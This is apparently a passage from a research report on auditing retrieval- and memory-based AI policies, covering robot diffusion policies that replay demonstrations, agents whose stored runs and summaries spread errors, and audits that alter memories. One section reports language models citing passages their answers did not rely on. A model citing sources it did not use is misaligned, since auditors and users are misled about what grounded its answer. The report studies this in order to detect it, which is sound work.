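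In every kind of scene, the policy replayed one of its training sequences almost exactly. When the cup was between trained positions, the policy followed the demonstration for one of the surrounding positions instead of blending the demonstrations. When unfamiliar objects were in view, the closest demonstration still scored near 1 and the second closest near 0. Even when the policy was shown a picture of a cat or dog, its output closely resembled a training sequence. On such inputs, it tended to return to the same one or two sequences.

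These tests differ in how strong their evidence is. Any well-trained policy should score near 1 at a trained position. When the cup stood at a trained position beside a new object, replaying the demonstration for that position was also correct, so a policy that ignored the object would have scored just as well. The tests at in-between positions are better evidence, because blending would have produced a clearly different score. The result with animal pictures is striking, but the pictures replaced only one of the two camera views, so the wrist camera could still have supplied useful information.

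The researchers attribute this to the network having far more capacity than its data require. To illustrate, they trained a network with about 9.5 million parameters to generate points on the outline of a star. It reproduced only the training points when given 20 of them, but the whole outline when given 100,000. In another test, they stopped training a diffusion policy when its error on held-out data was lowest, the usual way to prevent memorization, but it could not yet accurately reproduce even the training movements.

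If the finding holds more widely, some of the failures in this report also affect systems that people don't usually describe as retrieval-based. Like the lender that approved an applicant with an income of 300, the diffusion policy gives an ordinary-looking answer to an input unlike anything in its data. An auditor can find the distance of 258 in the lender's records, but the diffusion policy doesn't provide a list of neighbours or a distance. Its movements on a strange input may even look skilled, because they copy a person's.

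An auditor who has the training demonstrations could compute the similarity score after a run and identify the demonstration that the robot copied. This would partly restore the missing record, but it would not explain why the network produced that sequence, because similar outputs do not prove that the network searches internally for a similar image. He and colleagues propose such a search as a hypothesis, and their experiments mainly test its visible consequences.

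### An explicit lookup table

To test whether looking up a stored movement is enough for the task, He and colleagues built the Action Lookup Table, a policy that does this explicitly. Its encoder combines both camera images with the position and orientation of the robot's gripper. Contrastive training pulls together the embeddings of two altered copies of the same moment and pushes apart those of different moments.

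The policy stores an embedding of every demonstrated moment, along with its demonstration number and frame. During a run, it finds the stored embedding with the highest cosine similarity to the current one, where 1 means the two point in the same direction and 0 means they are at right angles. If the highest similarity is below a threshold, the robot switches to a safe fallback. Otherwise, it replays the stored movement from the matching frame, so an auditor can trace each replayed movement to a specific moment in a demonstration.

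The lookup table took about 0.009 seconds to choose a movement, compared with 2.65 seconds for the diffusion policy, and needed 45.5 megabytes instead of 5.3 gigabytes. He and colleagues also tested a search that compared raw pixels. The table below gives their results in familiar scenes and in seven altered ones where the cup stayed at a trained position.

| Policy | Right sequence, familiar scenes | Completed robot runs, familiar scenes | Seven altered scenes |
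|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel search | 100% | 63.3% | 6 right, 1 wrong |
| Diffusion policy | 100% | 100% | 5 right, 2 wrong |
| Lookup table, images and gripper position, threshold 0.9 | 100% | – | 2 right, 5 flagged |
| Lookup table, images only, threshold 0.9 | 100% | – | 7 flagged |
| Lookup table, images only, threshold 0.75 | 100% | 100% | 5 right, 2 flagged |

The pixel search found the right demonstration every time in familiar scenes but completed fewer than two thirds of its runs. A likely reason is that small errors during a run produce images that differ from all the recorded ones, and raw pixels are sensitive to small shifts. An auditor who checked only whether the policy retrieved the right case would have given it a perfect score.

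The image-only version with the strict threshold of 0.9 flagged all seven altered scenes. The other image-only version, with a threshold of 0.75, flagged two and chose the right sequence in the other five, so the strict version would have stopped the robot in five scenes that it could have handled. He and colleagues count a flag as correct detection even when the match is right, because the scene had changed. That is reasonable for a novelty detector, but it means that a flag does not predict failure. Choosing between the thresholds requires judging how harmful an unnecessary stop is compared with a wrong movement, and seven scenes are too few to estimate how often either would happen.

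Adding the gripper's position changed which scenes the policy flagged. One altered scene fell below even the looser threshold when the policy used images alone, but passed the strict one when it also used the gripper's position. A familiar arm position can apparently offset an unfamiliar image, although the two versions may not be exactly comparable because including the position changes what the embedding represents. The match in that scene was correct, but the same effect could keep the policy from flagging a change that matters.

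These results come from one task on one robot, with 30 demonstrations. He and colleagues do not know whether the lookup table would perform as well with more data. They also report that the table needed careful tuning of the threshold, the length of training and a setting in the contrastive training. The table's success shows that lookup is enough for this task, which makes memorization by the diffusion policy more plausible but does not prove it.

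### More data and larger models

A workshop version by He, Liu and colleagues added two simulated benchmarks to the cup experiment. *Demystifying Robot Diffusion Policies*, the version for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, also compared the diffusion policy with two other kinds of policy trained on the same data. ACT, a network that predicts several movements at once, blended demonstrated movements but was unreliable in unfamiliar scenes. GR00T, a large model previously trained on a great deal of other data, blended movements and also coped with unfamiliar scenes. The conference slides by He, Sznaier Camps and colleagues (2026) describe GR00T more cautiously, as showing a mixture of blending and memorization in unfamiliar scenes.

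Robot networks therefore do not all replay demonstrated actions. Pretraining on other data seems to reduce replay, although the evidence is limited to one model on one task. ACT's failures also show that a policy can stop copying demonstrations without becoming more reliable.

In *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*, Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used an artificial task to test how the amount of training data affects copying. Each situation was a list of 16 numbers, only one of which mattered, and four separate ranges of action were equally correct. They trained diffusion policies on different amounts of data and counted an output as a copy if it came very close to a stored action in all 16 of its dimensions. New actions from the demonstrator almost never came that close by chance.

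The policy mostly copied when it had 1,000 situations with one recorded action each, but with 100,000 it copied almost nothing and matched the demonstrator's full range of actions well. Robot data sets usually fall in between. Grachev and colleagues' demonstrations contain about 80 stored moments each, so a hundred similar ones would provide about 8,000. But camera images vary in many more ways than 16 numbers do, so the same number of examples covers them more sparsely. Chia and colleagues conclude that diffusion policies for robots usually operate in or near the range where they memorize.

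Chia and colleagues' results differ from those of He and colleagues on what happens away from the stored cases. As situations moved further from the training data, the policy with one action per situation copied less, but it still gave nearly the same action each time it was run on the same situation. This would be harder to audit than replay, because the action matches no demonstration and repeated runs give no sign of uncertainty. Both findings may be right, because Chia and colleagues drew their new situations from the same range as the training data, whereas a picture of a dog is outside any such range. Chia and colleagues also measured closeness relative to the average distance between two of the demonstrator's actions in the same situation, while He and colleagues measured it relative to the distance between the two closest demonstrations.

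In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2026) evaluated diffusion policies and related methods on standard imitation benchmarks. According to Chia and colleagues, Pan's team found that these policies seldom produce more than one type of action in a given situation, and attributed this to sparse data because the same policies learned both of two valid actions when the data were dense.

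Chia and colleagues address this by asking the demonstrator for several actions from exactly the same situation. In a simulated truck-unloading task, ten samples from a policy trained this way covered three of the four available grasps, while ten from an ordinary policy all used the same one. The method requires a demonstrator who can return to the same state, which usually means a simulator or a planning program. Similarly, if a case base records only one action per case, an auditor cannot tell whether that action was the only good choice or one of several.

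### Using the difference from each neighbour

Retrieval may still be a reasonable way to handle unfamiliar states. A standard imitation network can also drift into states that no demonstrator visited, and its output there may be erratic. Pfeifer and colleagues designed their difference-aware policy for this problem. Its network adjusts each neighbour's action using the difference between the stored state and the present one. In the basic version, the policy then takes a plain average of the adjusted actions, which smooths out erratic ones.

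Suppose every demonstration begins with a robot's gripper 2 to 5 cm from a peg, and the gripper is now 6 cm away. No stored state matches this position, but the closest differs by only 1 cm, and the network was trained on many pairs of states 1 cm apart. It can apply what it learned from those pairs to the unfamiliar position.

The gains were large on four simulated walking and hopping tasks. The table gives average rewards over 100 trials, where higher is better.

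| Task | Copy the nearest case | Average the neighbours' actions | Standard network | Difference-aware policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 712 | 1,704 | 2,314 | 3,546 |
| Ant | −306 | 847 | 2,376 | 4,383 |
| Walker | 419 | 1,485 | 2,658 | 4,894 |
| HalfCheetah | −179 | 1,946 | 1,063 | 5,515 |

Copying did worst on all four tasks, and VINN-style averaging beat the standard network on only one, so the most transparent policies were among the weakest here. On a real robot that had to screw a leg into a tabletop, the difference-aware policy succeeded in 92% of 50 trials, compared with 44% for a standard policy. Both used diffusion networks, so explicit retrieval provided a benefit that ordinary training on the same demonstrations had not. The difference-aware policy also did better in a maze where nearby positions require opposite movements, with a success rate of 57% compared with 25%.

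To explain the advantage, Pfeifer and colleagues examined six simulated runs where the standard network failed and theirs succeeded. They identified the step in each run at which the rewards began to differ. In all six, the robot's state at that step was less likely than 99% of the training states, but its differences from its neighbours were within the usual range. This fits the peg example, though the runs can only illustrate the explanation, because there were just six and they were selected for this pattern of success and failure.

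In another test, the researchers let a standard network run towards failure and copied the simulation every ten steps so that the difference-aware policy could take over in the copy. That policy could recover until about halfway through a block-stacking run and about 80% of the way through a hopping run. The researchers describe the states it handles well as slightly out of distribution. A cat in front of the camera is a different kind of problem, because the scene would differ from every neighbour in an unfamiliar way.

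The design is harder to audit than VINN. On the stacking task it worked best with about 500 neighbours, out of roughly 4,200 stored moments, and nobody can review that many for each movement. With very few neighbours, it did worse than a standard network. Pfeifer and colleagues also removed parts of the input and found that the differences were essential and random neighbours worked poorly, but leaving out the neighbours' actions did only modest harm. The network seems to use the stored cases mainly as reference points for working out an action, so explaining a movement as a repetition of what a demonstrator did would be misleading.

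### Staying close to the nearest case

The memory-consistent networks of Sridhar and colleagues use stored actions more directly, by mixing the nearest one with a network's output. Suppose actions range from −1 to 1, the nearest stored action is 0.5, and its weight fades as e^(−d), where d is the input's distance from the stored case. At a distance of 0.1, the mixed output must lie between 0.36 and 0.55, whatever the network computes. At a distance of 3, it can lie anywhere from −0.93 to 0.98, nearly the whole range. An auditor who doesn't understand the network can therefore roughly predict what the policy will do near a stored case, but not what it will do on a novel input.

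The method keeps only some of the demonstrated moments as cases. To choose them, it spreads a chosen number of points across the data, then replaces each point with the closest real record. It performed best when it kept about 10 to 20% of the data. Keeping more lowered performance towards that of plain nearest-neighbour copying, and choosing the cases at random also worked much worse. For tasks with 25 human demonstrations, or about 5,000 moments, 10% is 500 cases, which is few enough for a person to inspect in full. Each movement depends on only one of these cases.

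Sridhar and colleagues tested ten tasks with three types of network, and adding the stored cases improved every type. Trained on human demonstrations, the simplest network with stored cases scored 33% higher than the best alternative at turning a pen in a simulated hand. It scored 262 at hammering a nail, compared with −11 for the best alternative. In a driving simulator, the advantage was 27%. In a simulated kitchen, adding stored cases to a diffusion policy raised the share of runs in which it handled four objects from 99% to 100%, and the share in which it handled all five from 2% to only 8%.

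These results show improvement on familiar tasks. In the simulated-hand tasks, for example, the goal is randomised for each run, but the hand and the type of task are the same as in the demonstrations. *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning* (Gavenski and Rodrigues, 2025) criticises imitation benchmarks in general for varying too little between training and testing. The gains are good evidence that stored cases help a robot recover from its own small errors, but little evidence of how it would handle a new kind of object or room.

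## Long-run experiments: language-model agents that reuse their own records

Many language-model agents store their own runs as new cases, unlike a robot with a fixed set of demonstrations. For each task, the agent retrieves its most similar past runs and acts with them in its prompt. The system then decides whether to store the new run. After a few thousand tasks, most of the cases an auditor finds may be the agent's own earlier output.

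### Choosing which runs to store

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran this loop with three agents. Most of their experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

- The health-records agent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about a hospital database. It answered 2,392 questions, with four past questions in each prompt.
- The driving agent plans a car's path for the next three seconds. It planned 2,000 paths, with one past scene in each prompt.
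- The intrusion-detection agent identifies network attacks from measurements of traffic. It classified 1,200 samples, with three past ones in each prompt.

Each agent started with 100 or 180 records and followed one of four storage rules: add nothing, add every run, add runs that a language model judged successful, or add only runs that matched the known right answer. Xiong and colleagues describe the last rule as human evaluation, but they used the answer key to simulate the human. The table gives the success rate under each rule, with the final number of records in brackets.

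| Rule | Health records | Driving | Intrusion detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store nothing new | 16.9% (100) | 40.5% (180) | 60.3% (100) |
| Store everything | 13.0% (2,411) | 32.5% (2,125) | 60.0% (1,300) |
| Language-model judge | 31.4% (1,881) | 37.0% (1,161) | 60.7% (1,083) |
| Strict selection | 38.9% (1,012) | 50.9% (1,178) | 63.3% (860) |

Storing everything was worse than storing nothing new for two agents and made almost no difference for the third. The number of records does not explain these results, because on the driving task the judge and the strict rule left almost equally large memories, but their success rates differed by 14 points.

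The table also gives a rough idea of how many bad records the judge accepted. The judge added 981 driving runs to the original 180, but only about 740 of the 2,000 runs succeeded, so at least 240 of the added runs were failures. For health records, at least 1,000 of the 1,781 added runs were wrong. The agent for that task still did much better with the added runs than with its 100 original records alone, so a wrong record is not always useless. Code that gives the wrong answer may still show which database table to search.

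### Copied errors

Xiong and colleagues also measured how closely each agent followed its records. In the health-records task, they used embeddings to compare each new question with the retrieved questions, and a code-plagiarism detector to compare the new code with the retrieved code. As the memory grew, the average similarity of both inputs and outputs rose. They call this the experience-following property, and found the same pattern in the driving task with two stronger models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

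This correlation does not prove that the agents copied their records, since similar questions should have similar answers anyway. The results with bad records are more convincing evidence of copying. When Xiong and colleagues added random noise to the paths in the driving agent's original records, its success rate dropped quickly within 500 tasks, even though it stored no new records. With the noisier rules for storing records, success also stayed low even when the retrieved scenes closely resembled the current one.

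Experience-following can help an auditor, because a closely matching record is a fair guide to what the agent did and why. With the small fixed memory, both input and output similarity were low, which suggests that the records explain less of a decision when the input is unfamiliar and the language model has to rely more on its training.

Copying becomes more harmful when the agent stores the results. Suppose that in one stored run on health data, the agent calculated patients' ages from the wrong date. It repeats the mistake in four similar questions and stores those runs too. The next search may return all four, which agree only because they copy the same error. Xiong and colleagues call this error propagation.

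To measure how errors in the agent's stored paths affected driving, the researchers repeated each task with the same retrieved scenes but replaced those paths with the correct ones. The correct paths gave better results from the start. The gap widened over time when the agent stored everything or used the language-model judge to choose what to store. Under strict selection, the gap narrowed, and after roughly 2,000 tasks the agent did slightly better with its own paths.

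### Deleting records that did not help

A record can also be correct but unhelpful. Xiong and colleagues use the term misaligned experience replay for records whose inputs resemble the present task but which, once retrieved, do not lead to similar outputs. Their remedy is to delete records according to how well the agent did when it used them. The system deletes record i if

nᵢ > n and (1/nᵢ) · Σ Φ(m) ≤ β, summed over the nᵢ tasks m for which it retrieved the record

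Φ(m) is the evaluator's score for task m, such as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The minimum count n protects records with too little history from deletion. For health records with strict evaluation, n was 5 and β was 0.7. A record the agent had used in six tasks would be deleted if four had succeeded, for an average of 0.67, but kept if five had, for an average of 0.83.

With strict evaluation, this rule raised success from 38.9% to 42.7% for health records, from 50.9% to 51.8% for driving and from 63.3% to 67.7% for intrusion detection. With the language-model judge, it made little difference for health records but lowered success from 37.0% to 34.0% for driving and from 60.7% to 53.1% for intrusion detection. The judge had already accepted failures as successes, and its mistaken scores now caused the system to delete good records too. Its instructions for driving let it count even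 small forward movements as success.

Even with an accurate judge, the rule can't distinguish a bad record from a good one that the agent uses mainly for hard tasks. A record that raises success on a difficult kind of task from 20% to 60% is valuable, but its average of 0.6 is below the threshold.

A simpler rule deleted any health record that the agent had not retrieved during a period of 200 tasks. Under strict selection, it cut the memory from 1,012 records to 302 without lowering success. However, a rarely retrieved record, like the pivotal cases of Smyth and Keane, may be the agent's only one for a rare situation. A test on familiar tasks would hardly reveal that such a record was missing.

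### Unfamiliar tasks and mismatched records

Xiong and colleagues tested a change in the kind of task. They sorted the health-records and driving tasks into three clusters by their embeddings, then gave the agents one cluster after another instead of a mixture. Overall, success stayed close to its level with the mixture, and the driving agent with strict selection did better. This is a mild test of novelty because only the order of the tasks changed. The original driving records were also a random sample of that agent's training data, so they probably included scenes like those in every cluster.

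A harder test is to leave out the relevant records. Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, did this with ALFWorld, a set of simulated household chores that an agent does through text commands. They divided the chore types into easy and hard. A hard chore may need an action that no easy one uses, such as heating an object when the agent has only seen how to clean one. The agent used Ministral 3-8B, a small open model, and retrieved four expert runs from a fixed memory at the start of each chore.

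| Stored runs | Success on easy chores | Success on hard chores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2% | 0.0% |
| Easy chores only | 63.0% | 7.1% |
| Hard chores only | 40.2% | 62.8% |
| Both | 63.5% | 65.0% |

When the agent could retrieve only runs of easy chores, it completed about four of the 61 hard chores, although it still retrieved four runs every time. Having only runs of hard chores hurt its performance on easy chores much less, perhaps because hard chores often include the steps of easy ones.

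The pattern was less clear in ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments. On hard tasks, the agent succeeded 17.7% of the time with records of easy tasks, 13.0% with records of hard tasks, and 5.1% with no records. An auditor therefore can't assume that records of the same type of task are more useful.

Searching the records again before every action did not reliably help. On hard chores with both kinds of record available, it lowered the success rate from 65.0% to 55.7%. Ferraz and colleagues suggest this happened because the agent's earlier actions stay in the prompt while the records that led to them disappear. Repeated searching also makes auditing harder, because an auditor would need a separate list of records for each action.

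Training Ministral to use retrieved runs helped it complete more hard chores. After ordinary training on easy chores, it completed 34.4% of the hard ones, or 67.2% if it could retrieve two runs of hard chores. A version trained with retrieved runs reached 88.5%. That version still did well when the memory held only five runs of each hard type, but it lost its advantage over the version with ordinary training when there was nothing to retrieve.

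Ferraz and colleagues also gave the agent a second attempt at each hard task, with only the first attempts in its memory. It failed all 61 hard chores the first time, but remembering those failures substantially improved the second attempts of the version trained with retrieval. On ScienceWorld, the same procedure lowered success. The prompt labelled the failed runs as failures, whereas the records of Xiong and colleagues contained only the task and what the agent did. This difference may partly explain why failures helped with the chores but hurt in Xiong and colleagues' experiment, and it is a good reason to store each run's outcome with its record.

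### When a summary replaces the runs

Many agents use a language model to condense their runs into general rules, which they keep in place of the full runs and rewrite as new runs arrive. This process is called consolidation. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested it on puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test in which the solver sees pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one into the other.

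Researchers chose 19 puzzles that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had solved without any memory. They then gave the model correct solutions to the same puzzles, one at a time, and had it update its memory after each. After ten passes, it solved only 10 of the 19. The paper's abstract gives 54% as the share of puzzles the model failed, but in the detailed results, about 54% is the share it still solved.

Part of this drop is probably due to how Zhang and colleagues chose the puzzles. A model that solves a puzzle once may fail it on another attempt, so its score on puzzles chosen for past success would tend to fall even without a memory. They also used a larger set of 33 puzzles and ran everything ten times. The average success rate was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one pass of consolidation and 38.5% after ten. The loss of about 20 points is therefore a better estimate of the memory's effect than the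 fall from 100%.

Over ten repeats on the 19 puzzles, the model also solved more when it consolidated all the solutions at once (70.0%) than when it consolidated them one by one (55.8%). Since the solutions were the same and all correct, the repeated rewriting must have caused the drop.

In one run, after ten passes through 19 puzzles of six types, the model's memory held a single rule: treat the largest object as a frame, erase everything outside it and hollow out the objects inside. The model then tried a new puzzle that only required erasing every object of one colour. It solved all ten test grids without the memory, but when it used the memory, it looked for a frame, hollowed out objects and got all ten wrong.

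Raw solutions worked much better. Zhang and colleagues streamed 400 solved puzzles to GPT-5.4 and tested it on 50 new ones of the same types. They put the whole memory in the prompt, so the results do not depend on how well a search finds relevant records.

| Memory after 400 solved puzzles | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 38.6% |
| Rules, rewritten after each puzzle | 43.2% |
| Rules, never edited or deleted | 50.0% |
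| Rules, deleted but never edited | 64.0% |
| Rules, never edited, each written without seeing the earlier ones | 70.0% |
| Raw solutions | 76.6% |

Even the best set of rules did worse than the raw solutions, so the model lost some information the first time it summarised a puzzle. Hiding the earlier rules from the model added 20 points, presumably because old mistakes could no longer influence new rules. This benefit disappeared when the model summarised eight puzzles at a time.

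On ALFWorld, over four repeats, the smaller GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 51.6% of the time without memory and 91.1% with shortened logs of individual runs, which the system never merged. With three published consolidation methods, its success rate was between 57.1% and 75.3%. Consolidation did better in AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps, where a consolidation method gave the best result for two of the four models.

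Some more capable models also did worse with memory than without it. Zhang and colleagues gave a coding agent full control of its memory for 400 updates and tested it on 50 puzzles. The share it solved fell from 78% without memory to 68% at the end with GPT-5.5, and from 28% to 18% with DeepSeek V4 Pro. It stayed at 22% with GLM 5.2 and rose from 40% to 48% with Claude Sonnet 5. All four had scored higher at some earlier point, but comparing the final score with the best of many earlier scores exaggerates the decline.

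### Rules that return after deletion

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, compared four kinds of memory. The first stores raw runs with their outcomes, the second rules inferred from runs, and the third both. The fourth, their own Anti-Persistence design, stores only raw runs and outcomes, but can write temporary guidance from them for each new task and discards it afterwards.

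The agent can show raw past runs without guidance, describe patterns from successful runs, outline a strategy, or list mistakes to avoid. To choose among these options, it checks which worked best on as many as ten similar past tasks. If those tasks are not similar enough on average, it uses the option with the best overall results. This fallback for unfamiliar tasks affects only the form of the guidance, and the agent attempts the task either way.

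Wang and colleagues tested three open models on household chores, online shopping and science experiments. Each agent completed ten rounds of 50 training tasks and then, with its memory frozen, a separate set of test tasks. The table averages results across the nine combinations of model and task set.

| Memory | Average success |
|---|---|
| Raw runs with temporary guidance | 59.9% |
| Raw runs | 53.5% |
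| Raw runs and rules | 49.3% |
| Rules only | 49.0% |

An agent without memory had an average success rate of about 41%, so every design helped overall. Adding stored rules to raw runs lowered success in seven of the nine combinations. In another experiment, the agents wrote guidance the same way but either discarded or stored it. On household chores, Llama-4-Scout succeeded 54.7% of the time when it discarded the guidance and 26.7% when it stored it. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, the difference was much smaller, 96.0% against 92.7%. Writing guidance for the current task therefore seems less risky than storing it for later tasks.

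Stored rules are also hard to remove completely. Suppose a lending agent stores the rule that anyone who owes more than half their income should be refused. It follows the rule for 20 applicants and stores the 20 refusals. An auditor then finds the rule unjustified and deletes it. The next time the agent looks for patterns in its runs, it finds 20 consistent refusals and may infer the same rule again. Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction. Deleting the rule also doesn't remove any other rules the agent has inferred from those refusals.

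The evidence that this happens in practice is suggestive. Wang and colleagues flagged a rule as harmful if tasks that retrieved it succeeded at least five percentage points less often than tasks that did not. In most of the six settings they examined, rules inferred from runs that had used a flagged rule were more likely to be flagged themselves, and the largest difference was 55 points. But a rule can also be flagged because the agent retrieves it mainly for difficult tasks, and rules inferred from those tasks would tend to be flagged for the same reason. The paper does not report how many rules were in each group.

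Temporary guidance reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because the guidance still influences the runs that the agent stores. In the shopping tasks, having GPT-5.5 screen each new rule before storing it raised the success of the rules-only agent from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding a fixed set of screened rules to the agent with temporary guidance lowered its success from 56.0% to 44.0%.

### Checking a summary against its runs

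A raw record shows what the agent received, what it did and what happened next. Parts of it can be wrong, such as the agent's explanation of its own actions or a judge's verdict that the run succeeded. A summary adds inferences about which runs belong together, why they succeeded and where the lesson applies. An auditor has to check these inferences separately, because they can be wrong even when every record is accurate.

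Suppose a language model condenses the six loan cases into the rule "approve anyone who earns at least 60". This fits the records, since C and F both repaid, but it omits that neither owed more than 15. The rule approves the applicant at (300, 150). An auditor with the original cases could see that the nearest one was 258 units away, but this warning is lost if only the rule is kept.

Like DerivAudit, this check requires the original runs, which an auditor can search for conditions the rule left out and results that contradict it. Zhang and colleagues describe a case where tracing a rule back to its runs was essential. GPT-5.4 had seen both successful and failed attempts at 200 puzzles, and one of its rules described how to shift the strokes of letter-like shapes. The rule was detailed and sounded plausible, but none of the puzzles worked that way. The researchers traced it to a line of code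 that recurred in the failed attempts.

Raw runs can also lack the guidance that shaped the agent's actions. Anti-Persistence keeps the actions but discards the guidance that the agent read beforehand, so an auditor would see only what the agent did. An operator could solve this by writing the guidance to a separate log that people can read but the agent cannot search.

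## Intervention experiments: changing the stored record and watching the decision

A log can list every case that a policy retrieved before it acted, but the retrieved cases may not have affected the action. To test whether they did, an auditor can alter the stored record, keep the present situation the same and see whether the action changes.

If a policy copies or averages stored actions, an auditor can work out by hand how changing a record affects the decision. The voting lender approved the applicant at (31, 6) by a two-to-one vote of cases B, A and D. If the auditor changes B's recorded decision to a refusal, the vote reverses and the lender refuses. If the auditor deletes B instead, C becomes the third neighbour, and because C was an approval, the lender still approves. An auditor who tried only deletion would conclude that B did not matter, because deletion tests whether the policy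 reaches the same decision without a case. Testing whether the policy responds to what the case contains requires changing its content.

Nothing else enters the lender's calculation, so the cases fully account for the action, given the similarity measure. This is not true when a network reads the cases. A language model may be equally likely to write a given action whichever case it reads, and the log would look the same whether or not the case affected the action, so the auditor has to measure the case's influence. Many of these policies also act partly at random, so the auditor has to fix the random numbers or repeat each run. Otherwise, a difference due to chance could look like an effect of changing the record.

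### Sources that a model cites but does not use

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested whether language models' answers depend on the sources they cite. They gave models questions with retrieved passages and asked for answers with citations. They then picked a number that appeared in both the answer and the passages, such as a date, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked again. A model that gave the false number had used the passages, while one that repeated the original number had answered from what it learned in training.

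Across six small open models, 1.2% to 15.7% of classifiable answers came from the model's training rather than the passages. Within one model family, this share mostly rose with model size. For the four largest models, 89% to 100% of the answers that came from training still included a citation, about the same share as for answers that used the passages.

The rates depend on the edit. The largest model kept the original date in 8.5% of cases when the researchers moved dates by two to five years, and in 17.6% when they moved them by more than a century. In a quarter of its records, the model gave the passage's false date but said it seemed wrong. More capable models may notice such edits more often, which would make the test harder to interpret.

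The usual way to verify a citation is to have another model judge whether the cited passage supports the answer. This was no better than guessing at detecting answers that came from the model's training rather than the passages. For one of the models, none of the 35 answers from training cited a passage containing the date they gave, yet the checker gave them a higher average support score than it gave the other answers. Methods that delete passages and measure the effect did only slightly better, partly because another passage, or what the model learned in training, can supply the same answer. After the auditor deleted case B, for example, case C supplied the same answer for the lender. The most accurate detectors compared the model's predictions with and without the passages, but they mainly detected whether the model could already answer without the passages. Even at the best setting,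 fewer than half of the flags were correct.

Most answers in these tests followed the passages, so a citation is reasonable evidence of influence on average, but an auditor can't reliably spot the exceptions. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) describes the same failure in legal reasoning, where a verdict can cite a real and accurate authority without depending on it. *ProvenAI* (2026) therefore scores citations and influence separately. It compares the cited documents with the ones that should support the answer, then removes each document to see whether the answer or its citations change.

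A model should also keep its answer when an edit doesn't affect the meaning. The agent tested in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) kept the right answer after 92% of rewordings but responded correctly to only 69% of edits that changed or removed the evidence.

### Altering an agent's past runs

In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered the memories of four kinds of agent that reuse their past runs. They shuffled the steps in the stored runs, substituted runs from unrelated tasks, or removed everything but the headings. They made similar changes to summaries of past runs, and in one test replaced the text with meaningless symbols.

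Emptying the raw runs or substituting unrelated ones sharply lowered success on most tasks, but altering the summaries usually made little difference. One of the agents, ReasoningBank, stores only summaries. Removing them lowered its success on all four groups of web tasks, but filling them with symbols had almost no effect. The benefit therefore came mostly from something other than the summaries' content, possibly just the presence of a block of text. An auditor who only compared the agent with and without its memory would have concluded that it was applying the lessons in the summaries.

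The effect of altering memories also depends on the task. With its memory intact, one agent correctly answered 62% of one set of 100 factual questions and 48% of another. With altered memories, it scored between 63% and 65% on the first set and between 43% and 47% on the second. The model could probably answer many of these questions from training, although a log would list retrieved runs for every question.

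These experiments mostly measured success rates, which can stay the same even if the agent acts differently. Ignoring an irrelevant run is also sensible, so a lack of response is not always a fault. A sharper test would change the record so that a specific, different action becomes the right one.

### The Counterfactual Memory Audit

Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026), in *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, built a test like this for robots. In their Put Back task, a robot takes a block from one of several trays and later has to return it to the same tray. By then the trays are empty, so the camera image does not reveal which one is right. The audit has four steps:

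1. Create two histories that the task allows, with the block coming from a different tray in each, and let the robot's memory record them.
2. Bring both histories to exactly the same present, including the camera images, the arm's position and the instruction. If any input differs, discard the pair.
3. Run the policy once with each memory, using the same random numbers.
4. Save both actions and score each one against both histories.

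The scores measure four things: whether the action changed, whether it headed for the tray that the memory indicated, whether the matching memory brought the block physically closer to the right tray than the other memory did, and whether the choice was right for both memories under every set of random numbers. Zhang and colleagues call a pair fully reliable only if it passes the last test.

They audited a policy called Mem-0 on Put Back and on Swap, in which the robot exchanges two identical blocks using a third tray.

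| | Put Back | Swap |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs tested | 64 | 24 |
| Pairs in which the action changed | 64 | 24 |
| Average size of the change | 0.054 | 0.059 |
| Choices that matched the memory | 72.9% | 50% |
| Physical benefit of the matching memory | 0.185 | −0.019 |
| Fully reliable pairs | 20 | 0 |

The average change in the action was about the same in both tasks, so an auditor who measured only that would have rated them alike. But in Swap, although the arm's path changed with the memory, the robot moved to the same tray for both memories in each pair, which was right for one history and wrong for the other.

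Each Put Back pair involved six decisions, one for each combination of two memories and three sets of random numbers. If every decision had an independent 72.9% chance of being correct, only about 15% of pairs would be fully reliable. The actual figure was 31% (20 of 64), because the errors clustered. When the correct tray was in one particular position, the policy chose it only 11.5% of the time, compared with 87% to 98% for the other three positions. An engineer would learn more from this breakdown by position than from the number of reliable pairs.

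Mem-0 had also completed 20 of 20 ordinary Put Back trials and 19 of 20 Swap trials. A robot can correct a bad first movement later, and the situations in the audit may be unusual. The researchers could not exactly recreate the Swap situations in ordinary runs.

Other experiments provide evidence that memory can control behaviour. Partway through ordinary Put Back runs, the researchers replaced the robot's stored history with one from an episode that had a different target. With each of two policies, all 48 continuations went to the target in the replacement history. When the researchers made the change early in the task, the robot's next movements did not yet point to either tray, although it later went to the one in the replacement history. A test that measures only the next action can therefore miss the influence of memory.

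In another test, clearing Mem-0's memory during Swap reduced its successes from 26 to 6 out of 36 episodes. Restoring one 4,096-byte component raised them to 20, as many as rebuilding the whole memory. Restoring parts of a memory one at a time could help an auditor find which part a decision depends on.

The results on a physical two-armed robot were much worse. In 32 Put Back runs, the robot completed the task's movements nine times and put the block in the wrong tray in five of those nine. With so few completed runs, the share of wrong trays is very uncertain. In 19 runs, the robot did not clearly choose a tray. Changing the random numbers altered the planned joint positions almost nine times as much as changing the memory did, so comparing one run with each memory would have been nearly useless.

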